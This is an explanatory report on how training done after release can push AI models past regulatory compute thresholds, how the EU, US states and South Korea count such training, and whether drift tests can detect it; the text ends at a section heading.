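# Checking whether deployed AI models stay within training-compute thresholds

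## What is a training-compute threshold, and how can a released model cross one?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by lawmakers, above which a company that trains an AI model has extra duties. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, is 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act treats general-purpose models above it as ones that may pose risks to society at large. Their providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties above a higher threshold of 10^26 operations.

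Most discussion of these thresholds concerns new models, for which a developer can calculate the number of operations in a planned training run and know before it starts whether the model will exceed the threshold. But companies also continue training models after releasing them, and other companies train released models further. A model that was below the threshold at release can therefore exceed it later, perhaps under the same product name and without any announcement. Whether anyone outside the company could notice depends first on which operations count toward the total.

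### How developers train a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a scheme for multiplying and adding them. A large model has several billion to a few trillion weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and predicts the next token. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training means feeding the model a passage, comparing its predictions with the tokens that followed, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

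Pre-training is the first and largest run of this kind, over trillions of tokens of text and code. It gives the model its general abilities. Any further training of the same weights is fine-tuning. The simplest form of fine-tuning uses the same procedure but replaces the general text with worked examples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning with no text to imitate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls it the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes the process for a programming model. The developer draws a problem from a large stock, has the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts,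 and changes the weights so that the better ones become more likely. This matters for the count of operations because the model has to write out every attempt in full, including the failures.

### Two rules of thumb

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication by a computer. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second and would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

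We can calculate the number of operations without counting them one by one. When a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies an incoming value by each weight and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token. This is called a forward pass, and it is all the computation needed to produce a prediction.

Training needs a backward pass as well. For each weight the computer now works out how the error depends on that weight, in order to know which way to shift it. It also works out how the error depends on the value that came in, in order to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these again takes a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass therefore costs 4 operations per parameter, and the two passes together cost 6. Hence the two rules:

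training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

generation compute ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

The first rule is fairly accurate despite its simplicity. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies it to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 given by a detailed calculation that includes the extra work caused by long passages. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

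Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Training it therefore takes about 1.9×10^11 operations per token, rather than the 6.2×10^12 that its full parameter count would suggest.

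Both rules apply to reinforcement learning, because the model first writes attempts (2 operations per parameter per token) and then learns from them (6). Training on every generated token therefore takes 8 operations per parameter per token. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that includes the same 8 and a further term that raises the total to 10 in the paper's setting, or five-thirds of the compute for an ordinary training token. The extra 2 operations are equivalent to one more forward pass.

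The share of compute used for generation can be much higher still. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4×10^13 operations to generate each move by search and only about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Updating the weights therefore took only about 0.2% of the compute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, and defenders of the measure admit this. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with better prediction, better prediction with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the one between compute and capability has weakened as developers learn to get more capability from the same number of operations.

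The advantages of using training compute are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. It is a single number that is easy to calculate. A company cannot easily reduce it without getting a worse model, but might well adjust its score on a particular test. Data centre owners can help to confirm it without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chip rental at roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, based on a price they call optimistic. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that the choice of safety measures should depend on that closer look.

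### A total that only goes up

A model's training compute is the total computation used to train it, so it can increase but never decrease. Compressing the weights so that the model runs on cheaper chips doesn't change the total, and neither does blocking certain kinds of answers. Any further training adds to it, even training meant to make the model worse at something, such as giving advice on weapons.

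Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 14 trillion tokens. By the first rule, its training compute is 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion = 8.4×10^24 FLOP. This is 16% below the EU threshold, and the developer releases the model.

Suppose the model writes a trillion tokens a day for its users. By the second rule, this takes 2×10^23 operations a day, so after 42 days the chips have done as much work answering questions as they did in training. The training compute is still 8.4×10^24 operations, because answering questions doesn't change the weights, however long it goes on. An observer who saw only the electricity bill could easily mistake this work for more training.

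A model can be trained while customers are using it, though. Cursor's *Composer*, the product page for the same family of programming models, describes "real-time RL", in which the company releases a version of the model to customers, treats their reactions as scores, and ships an improved version several times a day. These updates add to the model's training-compute total, even though the customers are only using the product.

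### The crossing

Some months after releasing the model with 100 billion parameters, its developer decides to improve it by reinforcement learning. The model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts at problems, and the developer selects 2 trillion of them for training, because the model learns little from attempts at problems it always or never solves.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
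| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing the attempts | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights | 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2×10^24 |
| Total | | 1.06×10^25 |

The total has risen by 26% and is now just over the EU threshold. Without the computation spent on writing the attempts, it would be 9.6×10^24, which is below the threshold, so whether the model crosses it depends on which operations the law counts.

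Five trillion tokens is also a lot of training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions single attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even at 100,000 tokens per attempt, that would be 50 million attempts.

An ordinary fine-tune, such as one that adapts a model to a company's own documents, might train 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens. That takes 4.2×10^20 FLOP, about 0.004% of the EU threshold. The developer in the example was 1.6×10^24 FLOP below the threshold and would need about 3,800 such fine-tunes to reach it.

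Published figures for older-style fine-tuning are similarly small compared with pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 3.5×10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training. The research institute AllenAI later made a version called Tülu 405B by training the same model to prefer better answers over worse ones. That step took about 5×10^20 FLOP, almost 100,000 times less than pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024) likewise put fine-tuning at typically around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training.

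A released model can cross the 10^25 threshold only if it was already close or if the later training is very large. If later training adds 1% to a model's compute, only a model that starts above 9.9×10^24 will cross. A model that starts at 5×10^24 has to double its total, and one that starts at 10^24 needs further training that uses nine times its original compute.

### How large later training has become

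Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that fine-tuning used so little compute that measuring it for every fine-tuned version would be a burden and would barely change the result. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it quickly became outdated.

The first clear sign of this shift was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that works through problems at length before answering. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its compute went into training after pre-training, which equals a quarter of the compute used in pre-training. They say they probably would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. The running example, with its 26% rise, is a model of this kind.

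By 2026, some companies were using far more compute to further train models that other companies had built. Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by continuing the pre-training on a large body of code and then applying reinforcement learning. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a statement by Cursor's Lee Robinson that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base. For the successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, Cursor says its own additional training accounts for 85% of the compute. Cursor gave both figures after users had found out about the Kimi base, and it had an interest in stressing its own contribution. The figures also combine continued pre-training with reinforcement learning. Even after a large discount, Cursor's share of the compute would be far above 1%.

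For each ratio, the right-hand column below gives the smallest training-compute total from which a model would reach 10^25 if its later training were proportionally as large.

| Case | Later training, relative to what came before | Starting total needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fine-tuning (Heim and Koessler) | 1% | 9.9×10^24 |
| Largest language-model-era case in 2024, robotics exception aside (Heim and Koessler) | 14% | 8.8×10^24 |
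| DeepSeek-R1 (Erben and colleagues) | 25% | 8.0×10^24 |
| Composer 2 (eWEEK) | 300% | 2.5×10^24 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | about 570% | 1.5×10^24 |

Cursor reports shares of compute rather than totals, but we can use the first rule of thumb to guess whether Composer 2.5 crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so its training would have reached 1.5×10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the threshold, after about 8 trillion tokens, and 10^25 after about 52 trillion. If Moonshot used between 8 and 52 trillion tokens, and if the 85% figure is right, then Kimi K2.5 was below the threshold at release and Cursor's training pushed Composer 2.5 above it. This seems more likely than not, since large developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens.

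Cognition, like Cursor, has added training to another company's model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a programming model that Cognition made by reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot had already put K3 through extensive reinforcement learning, but Cognition still raised its score on one programming test from 44.2% to 50.0%. Cognition does not say how much compute this took, but gains of this kind give companies a reason to keep training models that others have already finished.

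Figures for whole companies suggest the same trend. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other later training rise from 5% to 55%. These shares don't describe how compute was divided for any one model, because a company's total includes experiments and abandoned runs. The figures for the later quarters are also projections. Some of the growth comes from computation that doesn't update the model's weights. Lambert attributes the amount of compute used partly to the other AI models that grade the model's attempts at tasks, the systems that monitor it during training, and longer tasks. At Microsoft, the median attempt at a software-engineering problem took 93 minutes.

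Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that a developer with a fixed budget should spend the largest part on pre-training. In its model, the best share for reinforcement learning first grows with the budget and then shrinks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides experimental evidence, though on a tiny scale. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Larger models gained little from reinforcement learning on a measure that allows sixteen tries at each problem.

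But both results apply to a developer that pays for all of its model's training. A company that starts from somebody else's released weights gets the pre-training free, so the best way to divide a whole budget has little bearing on how much it will spend. This situation is more relevant to released models, and it may be why the most lopsided ratios come from companies like Cursor.

The best recent evidence on how many models are close to a threshold comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the company's statement that it used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and that these included some of the strongest models of their time. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the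 post points out that the very largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world and still be below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and further reinforcement learning could take it over.

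## How do the laws count training done after release?

The European Union counts the training a provider does after release toward the same total as the training it did before. If a different company does the later training, the EU compares the added compute with the compute used to train the original model. In that case, a model can pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without anyone having to report it. California, New York and South Korea use a threshold ten times higher, and each has its own rules for modified models.

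### The two EU thresholds

The lower EU threshold is 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data. The AI Act defines "general-purpose" models without a numerical threshold, but the European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Narrow models are an exception. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these rules don't apply to a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

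The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and classes it as a model with systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties. Providers that release such a model's weights under a free licence also lose their exemption from some of the paperwork.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which usually happens first. The developer in the running example was 1.6×10^24 FLOP below the threshold and planned to add 2.2×10^24 through reinforcement learning, so the model would cross when that training was about 73% complete. But the two weeks would start earlier, when the developer could work this out from its plan.

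The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts. Providers that expect to stay below 10^25 FLOP must still "closely monitor their actual and expected compute usage" for as long as the model exists. A provider that crosses the threshold must report the total to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at that figure.

A provider that notifies the Commission can still argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and meet the heavier duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so this argument gets easier for a model just above the 10^25 threshold as the best models improve. Citing safety measures won't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce.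 The Commission can also put a model that is below the threshold in the stricter class because of its capabilities.

### One model, one total

Whether later training counts depends on whether the result is still the same model. In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider or a contractor does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. Giving it a new version number therefore doesn't restart the compute count.

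The European Commission initially proposed a different rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working paper from April, presumed that a provider had made a distinct model with systemic risk if its modification took more than about 3×10^24 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the July text, notes that under the July text the provider's own later training never creates a new model.

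A provider could not get around this by describing a long continuation of training as a new pre-training run, because the compute that went into the existing weights counts toward the new model's total.

The European Commission's broad view of what counts as one model seems to give older models an odd advantage. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. A company that keeps training an old model therefore appears to keep the later deadline, even if the model crosses 10^25 FLOP before then. A competitor that pre-trained a new model in 2026 would not get the extra time.

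### "Prior to deployment"

A phrase in recital 111, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, suggests that training after release shouldn't count. Under the recital, a model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as through pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Read strictly, this would keep the running example at 8.4×10^24 FLOP however much its developer trained it after release.

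The Commission quotes the recital but draws a wider rule from it, under which providers should count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. There are good grounds for this rule. The article that sets the threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, without a cut-off date. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but do not let a recital override one. The recital also introduces its list with "includes", which leaves room for other items. And under the strict reading, a developer could release a half-trained model and finish training it afterwards without any of the additional compute counting.

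One could also argue that each update is a separate deployment, so the training behind it came "prior to deployment". The Commission can't easily use this argument, because it treats all the versions as one model, and the Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available for the first time. Cursor updates a model several times a day based on customers' reactions, which is especially hard to reconcile with the recital because the model is in use throughout its training.

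The European Commission's reading seems the better one, but it is not binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A provider facing a fine for failing to report that its model crossed the threshold after release would have a credible argument against the Commission's reading in court.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's list of what to count, in the guidelines, gives most weight to compute that ends up improving the model.

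| Providers must count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| The training behind any weights that the developer merged into the model or used as its starting point | Training a parent model used in distillation |
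| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Research that improved the model only by teaching its developers something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, called the parent. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

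In the Commission's example of discarded samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Attempts at problems in reinforcement learning fit this description, although the Commission doesn't mention them by name. The model in the running example generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer trained on 2 trillion of them. If only the compute for generating those 2 trillion counted, the total would be (8.4 + 0.4 + 1.2) × 10^24, or exactly 10^25 FLOP. The Act's presumption applies only above that number, so the model exceeds the threshold only because the discarded attempts also count.

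A developer could not get back under the threshold by excluding the failed attempts in the example as failed research. That exclusion covers experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded", which means whole experiments that add nothing to the model. The failed attempts came from the same run as the successful ones, like the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's illustration.

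The exclusion for public data looks more promising, but the argument for applying it would still be weak. If the developer published all 5 trillion tokens, it could argue that the 1.0×10^24 FLOP used to generate them no longer counted, which would bring the total down to 9.6×10^24. However, the Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That problem arises for developers that collect text from the web, not for one that generated the text itself. Publishing the text would also give competitors a large stock of free training material.

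The list is less clear about graders. Providers need not count the compute used to train a reward model, but the Commission doesn't say whether they must count the compute used to run one. They probably must under its general rule, since the scores help to improve the model. A grader with 100 billion parameters that read all 5 trillion tokens would use another 1.0×10^24 FLOP, as much as generating the tokens did.

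Erben and colleagues proposed different rules for some of these cases. They would count computation that updates the weights or depends on the model's current state, which includes reinforcement learning attempts. They would exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse, though they admitted that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation. Providers would also not have to track minor operations in detail if these made up less than 20% of the total and the regulator did not ask about them. Generating the reinforcement learning attempts takes about 9% of the compute in the running example, so under this exemption the developer might have left it out and stayed below the threshold.

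The two approaches differ even more for combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture of experts out of ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to train all the weights it combined, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

### When another company does the training

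The Act places its duties on the provider, so if another company trains the model further, the Commission first has to decide whether that company has become a provider itself. Its general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since this is hard to judge, the Commission adds a numerical test called the one-third criterion. Under this test, the company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

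The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same quantity of data takes more compute. A fixed amount would count small changes to large models but miss big changes to small ones.

In the running example, a third of the original compute is 2.8×10^24 FLOP. A company that ran the same reinforcement learning on the released model would use 2.2×10^24 FLOP, or 26% of the original. It could argue for a lower figure, because the Commission defines training compute for models outside the systemic-risk class as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". If this excludes generating the attempts, the figure falls to 1.2×10^24 FLOP, or 14% of the original. Both figures are below a third, so the Commission would presume that the company had not become a provider.

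The result changes if the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. The Commission then replaces the original's compute with one of its two thresholds. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier becomes a provider above a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22. The company in the example would use 66 times this second limit. It would therefore count as a provider only because it didn't know the original's compute, and could lose that status by finding out. Ordinary fine-tuning stays below both limits, since the typical job described earlier takes about 1/80 of the lower one.

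| Who does the later training | Calculation | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider, or a contractor working for it | 8.4×10^24 + 2.2×10^24 = 1.06×10^25 | The provider must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties |
| Another company that knows the original's compute | 2.2 ÷ 8.4 = 26% (or 14%) | Presumably not a provider |
| Another company that can neither know nor estimate it | 2.2×10^24 against a limit of 3.3×10^22 | Presumably the provider of a general-purpose model |

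The weights are identical in all three rows, so the model behaves the same in tests and in use. Examining it therefore cannot show which duties apply. A regulator would need to know who did the training, on whose behalf, and what they knew about the original model.

A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

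Cursor says its own training for Composer 2.5 took about 5.7 times the compute used to train the Kimi base model, which is well above the one-third criterion. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor is the provider, and its compute total includes Moonshot's because it started from Moonshot's weights. If that total is above 10^25 FLOP, as it probably is, Cursor has to notify the Commission.

### A model with nobody responsible

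In the table's second row, nobody has to report the modified model, although it took 1.06×10^25 FLOP to train. The original provider trained a model with 8.4×10^24 FLOP and is responsible only for that model. The modifier presumably doesn't count as a provider. The guidelines cover companies that modify a model already in the systemic-risk class, but they have no rule for a modification that moves a model into that class.

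The European Commission's April working paper proposed counting the original and added compute together. A modifier would be responsible if the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the combined total was above that threshold, and the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The paper explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk, since the original provider had no reason to. Erben and colleagues similarly advised that when one company continues another's training, notification should follow once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will pass the threshold. The final guidelines leave out the working paper's condition.

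The resulting gap is narrow. A modifier that uses no more than one third of the original model's training compute can raise the total to at most four-thirds of the original, so the total can reach 10^25 only if the original took at least 7.5×10^24. If the original took less, any company that trains the model past the threshold also exceeds one third and becomes a provider. The running example falls inside the gap.

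This gap could widen, though, if several companies modify a model in succession. If three companies each add a quarter to the training compute of the model they receive, the total almost doubles, and a model that started at 5.2×10^24 FLOP ends up above 10^25. The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications by different companies, so all three could stay outside the definition of a provider.

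The Commission could still hold someone responsible, because the one-third criterion is only indicative. It can decide in an individual case that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. This would make the modifier a provider, and the combined compute total would put its model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could also find that the original provider did the training. It considers control over the weights an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service and never holds the weights. Either way, the Commission would first have to find out about the training, and no one has a clear duty to report it.

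### California, New York and South Korea

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into American law. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its text includes in that total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU addresses post-release training in a recital and guidelines instead. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified one, and must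 notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

California has no one-third criterion. Its definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the company itself used enough compute to reach the threshold. Suppose the figures in the running example were ten times larger, so that the model started at 8.4×10^25 operations and later training added 2.2×10^25. If the original developer did this training, the total of 1.06×10^26 would make the model a frontier model. If another company did it, neither company would have used 10^26 operations, and probably neither would be a frontier developer. This gap is wider than the European one because it applies however small the original model is, and a modifier could more than double the total compute without being covered.

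New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from these at a compute cost of more than $5 million, whereas the EU does not count the parent model's training. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, with the same threshold, the same treatment of fine-tuning and the same $500 million revenue limit for the main duties.

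South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act requires AI companies to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any system whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by government decree, which is 10^26 FLOP. The system must also meet the decree's criteria for how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. The word "cumulative" suggests that fine-tuning counts, but the Act doesn't list the stages of training or specify how to treat a model that two companies trained in turn.

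| Law | Threshold | Does later training count? | Who has the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, according to the Commission | The provider; a modifier normally only above one third | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes, in the law's own text | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
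| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes, as in California | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Probably ("cumulative") | AI companies whose systems also meet the other criteria | In force, with fines on hold |

### Will the EU threshold stay at 10^25?

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise it to 10^26 and review it twice a year. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so even the lowest exceeded the number they wanted regulators to focus on.

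There is also a case for lowering the threshold, because a fixed one exempts increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but think regulators should deal with it mainly by other means, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so raising the Act's threshold to that level seems to have a larger downside than it did in 2025. The Act would no longer presume that these models pose a systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate some of the strongest models of their time one by one, based on their capabilities.

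Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. At the time, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. If the Commission adopts 10^26 and keeps the one-third criterion, another company could push a model past the threshold without becoming a provider only if the model started between 7.5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

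## Can monitoring and drift checks show that a model has been trained further?

Monitoring can show that a model's answers have changed, and the most sensitive methods can detect a single step of further training. But a software update or new hidden instructions can also change the answers, so a change doesn't prove that anyone trained the model further. An inspector who has the weights from before and after can rule out some of these explanations, but still can't work out how much compute the change took.

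### What monitoring collects

Post-deployment monitoring covers almost any measurement of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six kinds. These concern whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. A compute threshold would belong under legal compliance, but the difficulties the report lists there concern users who break the terms of service and keeping up with new policies. The report also lists a lack of direct visibility into a model's properties as a gap in every kind of monitoring.

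Monitoring mostly collects outputs, usage records and incident reports. Further training can affect all three, but so can other things. If a programming model begins to solve harder problems, its developer may have trained it further, or its customers may have learned to give it better instructions. Incident reports become more frequent as more people use a model. An inspector can estimate the compute spent on answering questions from the number of tokens in the usage records, but that compute doesn't count toward the threshold.

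A drift check sends the model the same prompts on different dates, which removes the influence of users. The answers will still differ, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. The inspector therefore has to test whether two batches of answers differ by more than two batches from an unchanged model would.

### Comparing answers from two dates

Suppose an inspector saved some answers from the model in the running example at release and wants to know, months later, whether the model has changed. The inspector can collect new answers to the same prompts and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a version for language models that would work here.

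The inspector first needs a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues asked the model to continue 25 fragments, each 100 characters long, from Wikipedia articles in five languages. The inspector then collects 10 answers of up to 50 tokens to each prompt, with the same settings as before. This gives 250 answers from each date.

The next step is to measure how far apart the two batches are. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and used this count as a measure of similarity. The distance between the batches is then:

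distance = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

Suppose two old answers share 12 tokens on average, two new answers share 14, and an old and a new answer share 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

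To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance of 4 or more, the inspector mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new batches and calculates the distance again. If only 8 of 1,000 such shuffles give a distance that large, the p-value is 0.008.

The inspector reports a change if the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, commonly 0.05. At that level the test wrongly flags an unchanged model one time in twenty, so an inspector who ran it every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. The test can also miss real changes. Its power, the probability that it flags a model that has changed, depends on the number of answers and the size of the change.

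The same procedure can compare two endpoints (online addresses where companies offer a model), or one endpoint with a copy of the weights that the inspector runs privately.

### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used simpler methods in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the study that made drift a public issue. They gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI labeled both versions by date, so users could tell without a test that it had updated the models.

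GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's answers to these questions also shrank from an average of 638 characters to 4, because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step and answered only yes or no. On another task, counting numbers with a certain property, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

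Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. An essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). In the first version of the study, the prime-number test used only primes, and Business Insider reported that GPT-4's accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. The essay tested both versions of the model on 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so it seemed that neither could do the task and only the default guess had changed.

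The 84.0% comes from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. It suggests that the March version could do somewhat better than guessing. The two results probably differ because the numbers were chosen differently. The essay's test excluded any number with a factor below 30, whereas about four in five composite numbers in the range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and are easy to recognise.

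The objection still holds up well. When Chen and colleagues didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap came from whether the model wrote out its working. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

The essay also assumed that models get their capabilities from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly affects behaviour. That was a fair description in 2023, but companies now use reinforcement learning to add capability.

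For compute thresholds, the direction of the change in GPT-4's score matters more than the size. If OpenAI made the June version by training the March version further, the score fell by 33 points even though the model's training compute had increased.

### Llama in 2024

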